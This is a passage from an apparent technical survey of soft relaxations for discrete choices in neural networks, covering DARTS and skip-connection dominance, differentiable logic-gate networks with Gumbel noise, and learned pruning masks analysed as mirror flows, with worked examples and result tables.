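Meanwhile, the weights keep adapting to the soft gates. If w is free to change in the example above, it may settle at 2 while the gate is at ½, and it then has to fall to 1 as the gate sharpens towards 1. If w is still 2 when the gate reaches 0.6, the output is 1.2, and the gradient pushes the gate back down, even though z = 1 with w = 1 fits perfectly. The result can therefore depend on how fast the weights learn relative to the annealing schedule. The gates also affect how fast the weights learn, since a weight behind a nearly closed gate receives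 little gradient, and this gives mask training a bias of its own. Changes in the scores can also cancel the schedule, because a gate does not change if β rises from 1 to 10 while its score falls from 1 to 0.1.

Even smoothing the whole loss would rarely satisfy the conditions of Hazan and colleagues' theorem, because networks are symmetric. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output, so it leaves the loss and its smoothed version unchanged. At the largest radius, the smoothed loss has only one minimum. The swap must leave that minimum in place, so the two units have identical weights there.

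Suppose that at half the radius the two units had different weights. The swapped copy would then be a second minimum, and centering would keep it so close to the first that both would lie in the same bowl. A strictly convex bowl has only one minimum, so the units must stay identical down to radius 0. The conditions can therefore hold only if some best network has identical units, but most useful networks need units that differ. The path then has to fork, as with the two-node graph, and randomness in the starting weights or the training data can determine which branch the network takes.

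Ordinary training may already smooth the whole loss to some extent. *Using Stochastic Gradient Descent to Smooth Nonconvex Functions* (2023) argues that the noise from random batches does this, with more smoothing at higher learning rates and smaller batch sizes. The standard practice of lowering the learning rate during training would then itself be a homotopy method. *Explicit and Implicit Graduated Optimization in Deep Neural Networks* extends the argument to training with momentum.

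This complicates experiments on gates, because a typical run lowers the learning rate while sharpening the gates. If a different annealing schedule leads to a different structure, the cause may be how sharp the gates were when the learning rate was still high. Separating the two effects requires runs that vary one schedule while holding the other fixed.

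## Choosing one operation from a list: architecture search and logic-gate networks

Many design decisions in a neural network are choices from a short list. A layer that processes images might apply a convolution, which slides a small filter across the image, or a skip connection, which copies its input unchanged. The softmax relaxation trains a blend of all the options, and rounding then keeps the option with the largest weight. In architecture search, this procedure often filled networks with skip connections and produced poor classifiers. Logic-gate networks use the same relaxation on a much larger scale, to choose one of 16 Boolean functions at every unit.

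### How DARTS searches

The best-known method is DARTS (differentiable architecture search), which Liu, Simonyan and Yang published in 2019. It designs a small module, or cell, and stacks copies of the cell to form the full network. A cell is a graph whose nodes hold intermediate results and whose edges each apply one operation. During the search, every edge applies all its candidate operations and outputs their weighted sum:

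m(x) = Σₒ θₒ·o(x)

Here x is the edge's input, o(x) is the output of operation o, and the weights θₒ are the softmax of learned scores αₒ. Researchers call the network that includes all the operations the supernet.

DARTS alternates between gradient steps on the ordinary weights w, to lower the training loss, and gradient steps on the scores α, to lower the loss on separate validation data. Ideally, w would be trained to convergence for every new α, but that would require a full training run per step, so DARTS takes a single gradient step on w instead. After the search, it keeps the highest-weighted operation on each edge and the two strongest edges into each node, discards w, and trains the resulting network from scratch. The hard objective is the accuracy of this retrained network.

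A search with this method took 0.4 GPU-days, against 2,000 for an earlier method based on reinforcement learning, according to a comparison in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021).

### Networks full of skip connections

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) made the failures clear in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search* by running DARTS on four small search spaces, S1 to S4. In S2, each edge could hold only a convolution or a skip. In S4, each edge could hold only a convolution or noise, an operation that replaced its input with random numbers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, DARTS put skips on almost all the edges in S1 to S3. In S4, it chose noise for five of the eight operations in the cell.

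Zela and colleagues repeated the test on two more image datasets, for a total of 12 benchmarks. A random search that also shared weights between architectures found a better network than DARTS on nine of them. The three exceptions were the benchmarks with the noise option.

They also built a space of only 81 architectures and trained every one, so they knew which was best. DARTS at first selected an architecture close to the best, but from about epoch 40 its selections got worse, even though the supernet's validation error had settled at a low value. Optimising the relaxed problem for longer therefore led to a worse discrete architecture.

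### Why the blend prefers to copy

Wang and colleagues explain the preference with a short calculation. Suppose that an edge should produce some ideal output m*. Let Vₛ be the variance of the skip's error, x − m*, let V꜀ be the variance of the convolution's error, o(x) − m*, and let C be the covariance of the two errors. If the skip has weight θ and the convolution 1 − θ, the error of the blend has variance

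θ²Vₛ + (1 − θ)²V꜀ + 2θ(1 − θ)C

Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives the best weight for the skip:

θ = (V꜀ − C) / (Vₛ + V꜀ − 2C)

If the errors are independent, with variance 1 for the skip and 4 for the convolution, then θ = 4/5 = 0.8. The blend's error has variance 0.8, which is lower than the skip's variance of 1, so the convolution is useful despite its small weight. If the errors are correlated, the skip's best weight can be even higher, and with a covariance of 1 it is exactly 1.

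In networks with many skip connections, successive layers tend to refine one shared estimate instead of each computing something new. The skip has the smaller error because it copies the edge's input, which is already such an estimate, produced by the whole blend on the previous edge, whereas a convolution supplies only one part of the next blend. To check that a DARTS supernet refines a shared estimate in this way, Wang and colleagues swapped two edges in every cell of a trained supernet. Accuracy fell only from 88.4% to 81.1%. A similar swap of layers in VGG, an older design without skips, cut accuracy from 92.7% to 9.8%. They also found that the gap between the skips' larger weights and the convolutions' weights widened as the supernet became more accurate.

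The weights in this calculation describe the best blend and don't measure how well either operation performs alone. Rounding many edges at once can make the network behave very differently from the blend. In a chain of ten edges with these weights, each edge passes on 0.8 of its input and adds 0.2 of a convolution's output. By the end, the original input has a weight of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and the convolutions have supplied the other 0.89. Keeping only the operation with the largest weight on each edge turns all ten edges into copies, so the output is the original input.

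A second explanation is that skips make the supernet easier to train. *Theory-Inspired Path-Regularized Differential Network Architecture Search* (2020) proves that the supernet's convergence speed depends more on the skips than on the other operations. Gradient steps on α therefore give the skips more weight. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, the skips gain weight because they help the supernet, which the user later discards.

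### Whether to blame the relaxation or the selection rule

Researchers proposed three main kinds of remedy, the first of which changes when the search stops. Zela and colleagues tracked the largest curvature of the validation loss with respect to α. Across 24 architectures from one search space, this curvature correlated at 0.87 with the test error of the retrained network. They stop the search when the smoothed curvature has risen by more than a third within five epochs, and return the architecture from five epochs earlier. Stronger regularization of w during the search also kept the curvature low and improved the results. Both remedies steer the search towards wide minima, where rounding α changes the loss less.

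The second remedy removes the competition between operations. Softmax weights sum to 1, so a skip gains weight at the convolution's expense. *Fair DARTS* (Chu, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) gave each operation its own sigmoid gate, so that an edge can keep several operations or none. It added a loss proportional to −(z − ½)² for each gate value z, which pushes gates towards 0 or 1. This loss has the same shape as the term that Ichikawa anneals. A loss based on |z − ½| pushed gates to the extremes too early, because its slope is as large near ½ as elsewhere.

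On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, DARTS replaced 11 of 19 layers with skips and reached an accuracy of 66.4%. Fair DARTS removed one layer and reached 75.6%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the relaxation, because Fair DARTS's independent gates also change the discrete problem by allowing an edge to keep both a skip and a convolution, which DARTS forbids.

The third remedy replaces only the selection rule. Wang and colleagues pick an edge at random and measure the supernet's validation accuracy with each of the edge's operations removed in turn. They keep the operation whose removal lowers accuracy the most, discard the others on that edge, and retrain the supernet for a few epochs before moving to the next edge. In S2, the skip had the larger weight on 12 of 14 edges, but on half of the edges the supernet did better with the convolution once it had adapted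 to the choice.

The table gives CIFAR-10 test errors in percent. The first three result columns come from Zela and colleagues and the last two from Wang and colleagues, who report the same figures for DARTS.

| Search space | DARTS | Random search | Early stopping | Selection by removal | Selection by removal, α fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 3.84 | 3.23 | 3.01 | 3.50 | 2.86 |
| S2 | 4.85 | 3.66 | 3.26 | 2.79 | 2.59 |
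| S3 | 3.34 | 2.95 | 2.74 | 2.49 | 2.52 |
| S4 | 7.20 | 8.07 | 3.71 | 2.64 | 2.58 |

In the last column, every operation kept the same weight throughout the search, so there were no learned scores. This worked about as well as learning the scores, and sometimes better. On NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark that lists the accuracy of every architecture in its space, the error was 45.7% for DARTS, 11.9% for selection by removal and 6.2% for selection by removal with equal weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that much of DARTS's poor performance comes from treating α as a measure of importance, and not entirely from how the supernet trains.

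Their evidence against the selection rule is strong, but their variance calculation does not explain why the new rule works. Suppose the remaining operation takes over the full weight after a removal. In the example above, removing the skip raises the error variance from 0.8 to 4, while removing the convolution raises it only to 1, so the new rule would also keep the skip. Its advantage must come from what the calculation leaves out. The new rule is based on the whole network's accuracy and is applied to one edge at a time, with retraining in between. Once several edges only copy their input, removing another convolution plausibly hurts accuracy more. Retraining alone accounts for part of the gain. On the original DARTS space, it lowered the average error from 3.00% to 2.85% with the old rule, and the new rule lowered it further to 2.61%.

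The relaxation still affects the result, because the supernet's weights are trained on a blend of operations, even if the blend is evenly weighted. The operation whose removal would most harm the supernet's performance may not be the best one for a network trained from scratch. A fair comparison is therefore one between complete procedures, each with its own relaxation and rounding rule.

### Architecture search after the dispute

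Most of this argument took place between 2019 and 2021, but later work still treats skip dominance as a problem to solve. In *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation*, Zhou, El-Khamy and Song (2025) started a search with a weight of 0.216 on the skip and 0.196 on each of four alternatives. Standard DARTS never overcame the skip's small initial advantage, but their method did and ended with the convolution that the benchmark lists as the right choice.

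The default version of their method penalises the average of the scores α. They attribute its success to pushing the scores to large negative values, but a softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so lowering them all equally does not change its output. In their own tests, starting from negative scores did not help. A likelier cause is the Adam optimiser, commonly used for α, which divides each gradient by its recent size. The penalty adds the same term to every score's gradient, and if that term is large, Adam would shrink the differences between the scores' updates and slow the rise in the skip connection's weight.

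*MIDAS* (2026) computes the operation weights separately for each input. Over 100 epochs of search, its cells stayed stable while those of DARTS filled with skips. *DASH* (2026) chooses between full attention and a cheaper linear form in each layer of a language model. It freezes the model's weights during the search and trains only the scores, so the weights can't adapt to the blend. *DASH* also tried a straight-through version but dropped it because it brought no consistent gain. *Active-DiNTS* (October 2026), a search method for networks that process 3D images, still listed the discretization gap as a known shortcoming, because rounding removes edges just below the cutoff even if the supernet relied on them.

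### Networks made of logic gates

A logic-gate network consists of units that each take two binary inputs and return one binary output. Two binary inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions, including AND, OR, exclusive OR, the two constants, and the pass-through gates that return one input unchanged. The connections are usually random and fixed, and training selects the gate for each unit. For classification, each class is assigned a group of output units, and the network predicts the class whose group has the most active units. These networks run very fast because computer chips are built from the same gates.

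In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) describe a relaxation with two parts. First, they extend each gate to inputs between 0 and 1 by treating inputs a and b as independent probabilities, so AND becomes ab and exclusive OR becomes a + b − 2ab. Second, they give each unit 16 scores, one for each gate, and the unit outputs the softmax-weighted average of all 16 gates. After training, each unit keeps the gate with the highest score.

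The blend can compute functions that no single gate can. AND becomes ab and OR becomes a + b − ab, so mixing them equally gives (a + b)/2. Mixing the two pass-through gates equally also gives (a + b)/2. The two mixtures therefore have the same loss, yet they round to different gates. Four numbers, one for each combination of inputs, are enough to specify any mixture's output, so the 16 scores are redundant. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) uses a smaller parametrization for this reason, and its conference version reports convergence in 8.5 times fewer steps. It attributes the vanishing gradients and rounding errors of deep logic-gate networks to the 16-score form itself.

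Rounding matters more in logic-gate networks than in DARTS, because the convolution weights in DARTS can be retrained after the search, while a logic gate has no weights left to retrain. The number of options is also far larger. A network with 12 layers of 256,000 units has about 10^3,699,056 possible gate assignments.

### Gumbel noise and hard choices

In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained networks of this size on CIFAR-10. Their method adds Gumbel noise to each unit's scores and uses only the highest-scoring gate in the forward pass. The backward pass uses the gradient of the Gumbel-softmax, so the method is a straight-through estimator with randomly sampled gates. Training reached the standard method's best rounded accuracy about 4.5 times faster, and the discretization gap was 98% smaller.

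They also found that 49.8% of units in the standard network, and 0% in theirs, had gate probabilities still about as spread out as at the start. The standard network was still improving when its 48 hours of training ran out, so part of its gap may come from unfinished training. Given enough time, soft training can close most of the gap on its own. *LILogic Net* (2025), which also learns the connections, ended soft training with a gap below 0.1 percentage points.

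Yousefi and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoothing. Let z be a unit's 16 scores, g the Gumbel noise, L the loss and J(z) the average of L(softmax((z + g)/τ)) over the noise. Their lemma is

J(z) = L(softmax(z/τ)) + (π²/(12τ²))·tr H + O(1/τ³)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to z/τ, and its trace, tr H, is the sum of the curvatures along each score. Minimising J therefore penalises curvature. They infer that a small τ, such as 0.1, gives strong smoothing and flat minima, and that a large τ, such as 2, gives almost none.

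The expansion supports the claim about large τ but not the claim about small τ, because it is a Taylor series in g/τ and is accurate only when g/τ is small. The standard deviation of g is about 1.28, so the standard deviation of g/τ is about 0.64 at τ = 2 and about 12.8 at τ = 0.1. As τ shrinks, the bound on the neglected terms grows faster than the curvature term.

To see the size of the error, suppose two gates have scores that differ by 0.5 and the loss is the softmax weight of the higher-scoring gate. At τ = 2, the exact average is 0.553 and the expansion without its remainder gives 0.550. At τ = 0.1, the exact average is about 0.62, but the expansion gives −0.09, even though an average of positive weights cannot be negative.

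The lemma also describes a soft forward pass, whereas the method makes hard choices. There, lowering τ changes the surrogate gradient but does not smooth the loss that the forward pass computes. The experiments with different temperatures are therefore better evidence than the lemma:

| τ | Final accuracy (%) | Steps to come within 1% of the best accuracy (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.6 | 972 |
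| 0.1 | 57.0 | 632 |
| 0.25 | 56.8 | 440 |
| 1 | 57.5 | 918 |
| 2 | 48.0 | 1,342 |

Training was fastest at an intermediate temperature τ, and final accuracy hardly changed between τ = 0.1 and τ = 1. Yousefi and colleagues also estimated the trace of the matrix of second derivatives and found that it fell with τ, as they had predicted. But their estimates were negative, and the trace cannot be negative at a minimum, whether flat or sharp.

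*Align Forward, Adapt Backward* (Kim, 2026) separated the effects of the noise and the hard choice by testing networks with both, with either one alone, and with neither. The table gives the peak gap, in percentage points, for six-layer networks that classified handwritten digits at τ = 2.

| Forward pass | Without noise | With Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|
| Blend of gates | 24 | 40 |
| One gate | 0 | 1 |

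Making a hard choice removed the gap, while adding noise to a blend of gates widened it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Yousefi and colleagues, noise without a hard choice had helped, though at a temperature of 1. Kim attributes the result to hedging by soft units, which can lower the loss with a mixture of gates even if none works well alone, while a hard unit has to use a single gate. At low temperatures, the hard method's accuracy with noise fell from about 98% to about 50%, while the noise-free version stayed stable.

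Hard choices do not always help. *PEML* (2026), which searches for the structure of trainable prompts for a language model, measured gaps of 0.7 points for softmax, 0.6 for Gumbel-softmax and 1.1 for a straight-through estimator. Despite its smaller gap, Gumbel-softmax had lower final accuracy than softmax.

### Confident gates that round badly

Rounding can produce a bad network even when every gate puts nearly all its probability on one option, as Gerlach (2026) proves by construction in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. A small example illustrates the construction. Suppose 1,000 units each choose between the constants 0 and 1, the network outputs their sum divided by 10, and the target is 1. If every unit puts probability 0.01 on the constant 1, the soft sum is 10 and the output is 1, matching the target. But every unit puts probability 0.99 on 0, so rounding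 sets them all to 0 and the output becomes 0. A hard network with exactly ten units set to 1 would also have matched the target.

With more units, each one can be arbitrarily confident while the error after rounding stays the same, so high confidence does not guarantee a low error after rounding. This does not show that training usually ends in such a state, since the perfect hard network is also an optimum of the relaxed problem. As in the chain of ten skips, the error arises because rounding removes many small contributions at once.

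Gerlach therefore separates the discretization gap from the discrete optimality gap, which compares the rounded network with the best possible hard network. The second gap is the relevant one for structural bias, but nobody can compute it for a large network, so the experiments compare ways of reaching a hard network. In one convolutional design on CIFAR-10, rounding only after training gave 64.6% accuracy, while switching every gate to its hard choice after 400,000 of 600,000 steps gave 66.4%. A schedule that froze gates individually, each once its predicted effect on the loss was favourable, gave 66.3%.

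The same experiments included CAGE, a method by Kim that uses hard choices throughout and adapts the temperature of the backward pass. It reached 63.3%, below the network that trained with soft choices until the end, although it scored higher than that network on two other designs. A forward pass that matches the final network removes one source of error but does not reliably lead to a better set of gates.

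The training method affects which gates remain. Yousefi and colleagues found a much more even mix of gate types in the first 11 layers of their networks than in standard networks. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) used a low temperature in the forward pass and a high one in the backward pass, and obtained the most even mix of the methods it compared. Some of these differences may only reflect how far each network had trained, because a unit that has not settled on a gate rounds to an almost arbitrary one.

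### The drift towards pass-through gates

In deep logic-gate networks, the favoured operation is again one that copies its input. With random initial scores, the average over 16 gates is close to ½ whatever the inputs are, so the signal fades from layer to layer. The gradient also shrinks to between a tenth and a fifth of its size at each gate. Petersen and colleagues solved this by starting every unit with about 90% of its weight on a pass-through gate. Networks deeper than six layers then trained well, and the largest model reached 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 61 million gates.

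They acknowledge that this initialization biases the trained networks towards pass-through gates, and Yousefi and colleagues say the convolutional networks converge mainly to such gates. This bias comes from the initialization rather than from competition inside a softmax. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* explains that later layers keep copying their inputs until the signals reaching them become clear, so training first builds a shallow circuit and then deepens it. Initializing with AND and OR gates instead lets all layers change at once. This gave similar accuracy at 4 and 20 layers, but left a clear discretization gap at 80.

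The bias is useful in hardware, because a pass-through gate needs a wire but no transistors. But it confounds research into how a task is best computed, because a trained network full of pass-through gates might reflect either a task that needs little logic or an initialization that was 90% pass-through gates.

### Choices that become readable code

The same kind of relaxation can produce programs. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) modifies the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that every part corresponds to a line of code. A transformer's attention heads move information from one position in a sequence to another. In the modified version, each head reads a few named variables, chosen from a list, and writes its result to a new one. A table specifies which value to look for at other positions, given the value at the current position.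 For example, one entry might have position 3 read from position 2.

If a table's input and output can each take eight values, the table has 8⁸, or about 17 million, possible settings. The method learns these settings and the choice of variables using Gumbel-softmax samples, with a temperature that falls during training. It then keeps the most likely option for each choice and prints the network as a Python program, which computes exactly the same function as the rounded network.

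The programs solved most of a set of small tasks, such as reversing and sorting short sequences, but their accuracy fell more than that of standard transformers as the sequences and vocabularies grew. Renaming the values of an intermediate variable, and updating every table that uses it, gives different code with identical behaviour. Two runs with different seeds can therefore learn the same algorithm but produce code that looks unrelated, so a test of seed stability has to account for such renamings before comparing the programs.

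## Pruning weights with learned masks

Pruning gives each weight in a network a mask value of 0 or 1 and removes the weights whose value is 0. The remaining weights can adapt to each removal, so the mask and the weights influence each other throughout training. Most researchers prune to make networks smaller or faster, and they compare methods by accuracy at a given sparsity (the fraction of weights removed). This comparison does not show whether two methods keep the same weights.

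### Four ways to choose the surviving weights

Gradual magnitude pruning uses no relaxation. Training starts with the full network, and at regular intervals the method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values until the sparsity reaches a rising target. Zhu and Gupta proposed a widely used schedule in 2017:

s(t) = S·(1 − (1 − t/T)³)

Here S is the final sparsity and T is the length of the pruning phase. With S = 90%, the schedule removes 52% of the weights in the first quarter of that phase and 79% by the midpoint. The masks are hard throughout, so the annealing affects how many weights remain, not how close the masks are to binary. The rule also ignores the scale of the inputs. A weight of 0.1 on an input of about 100 contributes more than a weight of 1 on an input of about 1, but the rule removes the smaller weight first.

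Louizos and colleagues multiply each weight by a random gate drawn from the hard concrete distribution and penalise the expected number of nonzero gates. They learn the mask and the weights together by gradient descent.

Learning gates this way can prune weights that are useful only in combination. Suppose that each open gate adds a penalty of 0.3, and that two weights lower the loss by 1 if the network keeps both but by nothing if it keeps only one. Keeping both is worthwhile, because the penalties total only 0.6. But if each gate is open with probability 0.2, making one of them more likely to open lowers the expected loss by only 0.2 per unit of probability and adds 0.3 in penalty, so training closes both. If each weight instead lowered the loss by 0.5 on its own, the reduction would be 0.5 per unit and training would keep both, even though the two pairs are equally good under the hard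 objective. Starting with most gates open avoids this problem, since at a probability of 0.9 the reduction exceeds the penalty.

Continuous sparsification (Savarese, Silva and Maire, 2020) drops the noise. It gives each weight a score s and multiplies the weight by a gate, sigmoid(βs). It penalises the sum of the gates and raises β exponentially from 1 to 200 during training, then keeps the weights whose score is above 0. The same trap exists here, because the gradient for each gate in the pair is proportional to the value of the other.

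Product parametrization replaces each weight x with m·w, where m and w are both trainable and can take any value. It applies weight decay to both, which shrinks them by a small fraction at every step. The method doesn't force m to be 0 or 1, and it prunes the weights whose products end up near zero.

### Magnitude pruning as a baseline

*The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks* (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019) compared magnitude pruning with two learned methods, hard concrete gates and variational dropout, on a translation transformer and the image classifier ResNet-50. Magnitude pruning did about as well as the more complex learned methods, or better. Hundreds of attempts to prune ResNet-50 with hard concrete gates produced either full accuracy with no sparsity or a sparse network that did little better than guessing.

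In those experiments, the networks kept training while they were being pruned. Magnitude is a much worse guide to which weights to remove when the remaining weights cannot adapt. *Reservoir of Importance* (Dinh, Ta and colleagues, 2026) pruned the Qwen2.5 language models so that two of every four consecutive weights remained, a pattern that some graphics processors can exploit. Its method, RoI, freezes the weights and learns a score for each one. It draws masks with Gumbel noise and anneals the temperature and the amount of noise. The table gives results for the 7-billion-weight model. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

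| Method | Basis for choosing weights | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | – | 9.03 |
| Magnitude | size of the weight | about 6,500 |
| Wanda | size of the weight times size of its inputs | 20.87 |
| MaskLLM | a learned score for each of the six possible patterns | 14.91 |
| RoI | a learned score for each of the four weights | 14.89 |

Accounting for input size when choosing which weights to remove avoids most of the damage from pruning, and learning the mask avoids more. RoI's four scores cannot represent every probability distribution over six patterns, but they can select any single pattern, so RoI and MaskLLM can reach the same final masks. Their perplexities are nearly equal, but this does not show whether their masks are the same.

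### Why a product of two numbers favours sparsity

Let f be the loss and d the rate of weight decay. Product parametrization minimises

f(m·w) + (d/2)·Σ(mᵢ² + wᵢ²)

For a given product x = mw, the penalty is lowest when |m| = |w| = √|x|, where it equals d|x|. The smooth penalty on the squares therefore acts as an L1 penalty on the product. *Smoothing the Edges* (Kolb, Müller and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two problems have matching local and global minima, so the change of variables adds no spurious minima. The paper extends this result to products of k > 2 factors, where the penalty is proportional to |x|^(2/k). This penalty shrinks large weights less than L1 does, but it is not convex.

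With constant decay, a linear model in product form therefore has the same solutions as the lasso, including the same decoys. But spred, the method Ziyin and Wang used to train neural networks this way, clearly outperformed a direct L1 penalty. Jacobs and Burkholz (2024), in *Mask in the Mirror*, point out that identical minima cannot explain this difference, so they look for the explanation in the path training takes.

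### The potential that guides training

Their analysis uses a mirror flow, a generalisation of gradient descent in the limit of tiny steps. Ordinary gradient descent moves x directly against the gradient of the loss. A mirror flow instead moves ∇R(x), where R is a convex function called the potential:

d∇R(x)/dt = −∇f(x)

With R(x) = x²/2, ∇R(x) = x, and the rule reduces to ordinary gradient descent. The potential matters when many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. In a linear model, a flow that starts at the minimum of R ends at the perfect fit with the lowest R. The potential thus acts like a penalty that doesn't make the fit worse.

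For a single weight, training changes m and w at the rates

dm/dt = −w·f′(x) − d·m and dw/dt = −m·f′(x) − d·w

The loss has no effect on the difference m² − w², because its contributions cancel. Only weight decay changes the difference, by shrinking it. Let a_t be half of this difference at time t, and let u₀ = (m₀ + w₀)/2 and v₀ = (m₀ − w₀)/2, where m₀ and w₀ are the starting values and m₀ is larger than |w₀|. Then

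a_t = 2·u₀·v₀·exp(−2∫d)

where the integral is the total weight decay so far. The product follows

dx/dt = −2·√(x² + a_t²)·f′(x) − 2d·x

Jacobs and Burkholz show that this is a mirror flow with a potential that changes over time:

R(x) = ½ Σ [x·arsinh(x/a_t) − √(x² + a_t²) − x·log(u₀/v₀)]

Here arsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine. The paper has errors in its constants that don't affect the argument. It writes α for d/2, so its exponent should be −4∫α instead of −2∫α, and its u₀ and v₀ are too large by a factor of √2.

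When w starts at 0, the logarithm vanishes. For weights much smaller than a_t, the potential is then close to a constant plus x²/(4a_t), which is an L2 penalty. For weights much larger than a_t, it grows roughly in proportion to |x|, like an L1 penalty. Early in training a_t is large, so the network can use many small weights. Weight decay then shrinks a_t, and the potential acts mostly like an L1 penalty, which favors sparsity.

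A model with two weights shows why this matters for the mask. Suppose that the weights must satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ = 2. The solution with the smallest L2 norm is (0.4, 0.8), which keeps both weights, and the one with the smallest L1 norm is (0, 1), which keeps only the second. When w starts at 0, the flow ends at a point between them that depends on the final value of a_t:

| Final a_t | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
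| very large | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.342 | 0.829 |
| 0.1 | 0.201 | 0.900 |
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.965 |
| 0.0001 | 0.007 | 0.996 |
| approaching 0 | 0 | 1 |

For small a_t, x₁ is about √(a_t/2), so it reaches 0.001 when a_t is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. Starting with such a small a_t would place m and w near 0, where both receive almost no gradient and training is very slow. Weight decay can shrink a_t to this value from 0.5 with a total decay of about 6.2, because a_t falls exponentially.

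The point (2, 0) also satisfies the equation with one nonzero weight, so it has the same L0 norm as (0, 1). Minimizing the L1 norm selects (0, 1) only because the second weight has a larger effect per unit, so the scale of the inputs biases which structure is found.

Turning weight decay off towards the end also removes shrinkage. In the earlier example of two true features and a correlated decoy, the decoy had a nonzero coefficient only because the L1 penalty shrank the true features' coefficients. The unpenalised fit is unique and gives the decoy a coefficient of 0. But the three axis vectors would still be chosen over the two nearly parallel ones, because both sets fit perfectly and the fit using the axis vectors has the smaller L1 norm.

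The guarantee about the lowest potential applies to linear regression with more weights than data points, provided the total decay stays finite. Jacobs and Burkholz also prove that a mask shared by all the weights of a neuron does not produce a mirror flow, so the theory covers only masks on individual weights.

Earlier work on mirror flows also dealt mostly with linear models. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends the theory to classifiers in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. It shows that different potentials can lead to the same solution in the limit, although some take exponentially longer. Two relaxations with the same bias in the limit could therefore produce different masks after a training run of ordinary length.

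### Weights that cannot change sign

In spred, m and w start with equal absolute values, so a_t is 0 from the beginning and the flow becomes

dx/dt = −2|x|·(f′(x) + d·sign(x))

The term in brackets is the slope that a direct L1 penalty would give. The factor 2|x| in front of it falls to 0 as the weight approaches zero, so the weight can never change sign.

The starting signs can therefore determine which weights survive. Take the equation x₁ + 2x₂ = 2 again, with no weight decay and a start at (0.1, −0.1). Because x₂ cannot become positive, x₁ alone must bring the sum up to 2, and the flow ends very close to (2, 0). In practice, large steps and noisy gradients may push some weights across zero.

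Jacobs and Burkholz suggest that spred beats a direct L1 penalty because it shrinks redundant weights exponentially instead of linearly. The equation supports this only for large weights. When |x| is below ½, as it is for most network weights, the product moves more slowly than a directly penalised weight would. At |x| = 0.05, it moves a tenth as fast.

The paper's own method, PILoT, starts with m² − w² = 1, so a_t starts at 0.5 and weights can change sign. It also adjusts the decay during training. In the first half, it raises the decay by 1% at a time while training accuracy is improving and the sum of the absolute weights is above a target, and lowers it otherwise. In the second half, it always lowers the decay.

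To test whether each method could recover known weights, Jacobs and Burkholz generated 40 data points with 100 features, only five of which had nonzero true weights. PILoT reached the true weights. The sign problem prevented Spred from reaching them with any of the seven decay schedules tried. A direct L1 penalty also did worse than PILoT.

### PILoT on ImageNet

For a larger test, they pruned ResNet-50 on ImageNet and compared PILoT with spred and STR. STR subtracts a learned threshold from the absolute value of each weight and sets the weight to zero if the result is negative. The unpruned network was 77.01% accurate. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the exact sparsity in brackets.

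| Approximate sparsity | STR | spred | PILoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.19 (79.55) | 72.64 (79.03) | 75.62 (80.00) |
| 90% | 74.01 (90.55) | 71.84 (89.26) | 74.04 (91.00) |
| 95% | 70.40 (95.03) | 69.47 (94.50) | 71.30 (95.00) |
| 97% | 67.22 (96.53) | 66.12 (97.19) | 68.49 (97.19) |
| 98% | 61.46 (98.05) | 62.71 (98.20) | 64.06 (98.20) |

PILoT had the highest accuracy from 95% sparsity upwards, but STR was better at 80%. That order depended on the training recipe. Without label smoothing, which makes the target labels less certain, PILoT reached 74.72% at 79% sparsity, compared with 73.03% for STR.

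The same research group later reported in *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization* (Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues, 2025) that PILoT on its own performs worse than two established methods, AC/DC and RiGL. AC/DC alternates between training the full network and a pruned one. RiGL keeps the network sparse throughout but regularly replaces some of its connections. Jacobs and colleagues attribute PILoT's weaker results to the slow movement near zero, which returns as a_t shrinks. They therefore drop the product and alternate between an ordinary gradient step, which can move a weight across zero, and a step that multiplies the weight by an exponential factor, which favours sparsity.

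### Recovering ten known features

These experiments compare only accuracy. *LaPrune* (Antczak, Wojciechowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested selection directly, on synthetic data with 200 features, exactly ten of them informative. Each feature had a learned score, and the inputs to a linear classifier were multiplied by a mask computed from these scores. After training, the mask was made hard, keeping only the ten features with the highest scores.

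LaPrune controls the size of the mask separately from its crispness. Each of n features with score rᵢ receives a mask value

pᵢ = F((rᵢ − b)/t)

where F is an S-shaped function. The method solves for the threshold b and the temperature t together so that

Σpᵢ = k and Σpᵢ² = k·(k/n + (1 − k/n)·γ)

The first equation fixes the sum of the mask values at k, here 10. In the second, γ sets how crisp the mask is. At γ = 0 every feature has the same mask value, k/n, and at γ = 1 the k features with the highest scores have mask value 1 and the rest have 0. Multiplying all the scores by a constant would change a mask with a fixed temperature, but it does not change this one because the method solves for t.

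The table gives averages over 20 seeds. LapSum also keeps the total at k but uses a fixed temperature, and DFTopK lets the total move away from k. The last column gives the share of mask values within 0.001 of 0 or 1 during training.

| Method | True features found, out of 10 | Accuracy after rounding (%) | Nearly hard values (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaPrune, γ annealed from 0 to 0.9 | 8.55 | 87.2 | 87 |
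| LaPrune, γ fixed at 0.9 | 8.00 | 88.2 | 91 |
| LapSum, fixed temperature | 7.95 | 80.7 | 0 |
| DFTopK | 5.35 | 85.2 | 0 |
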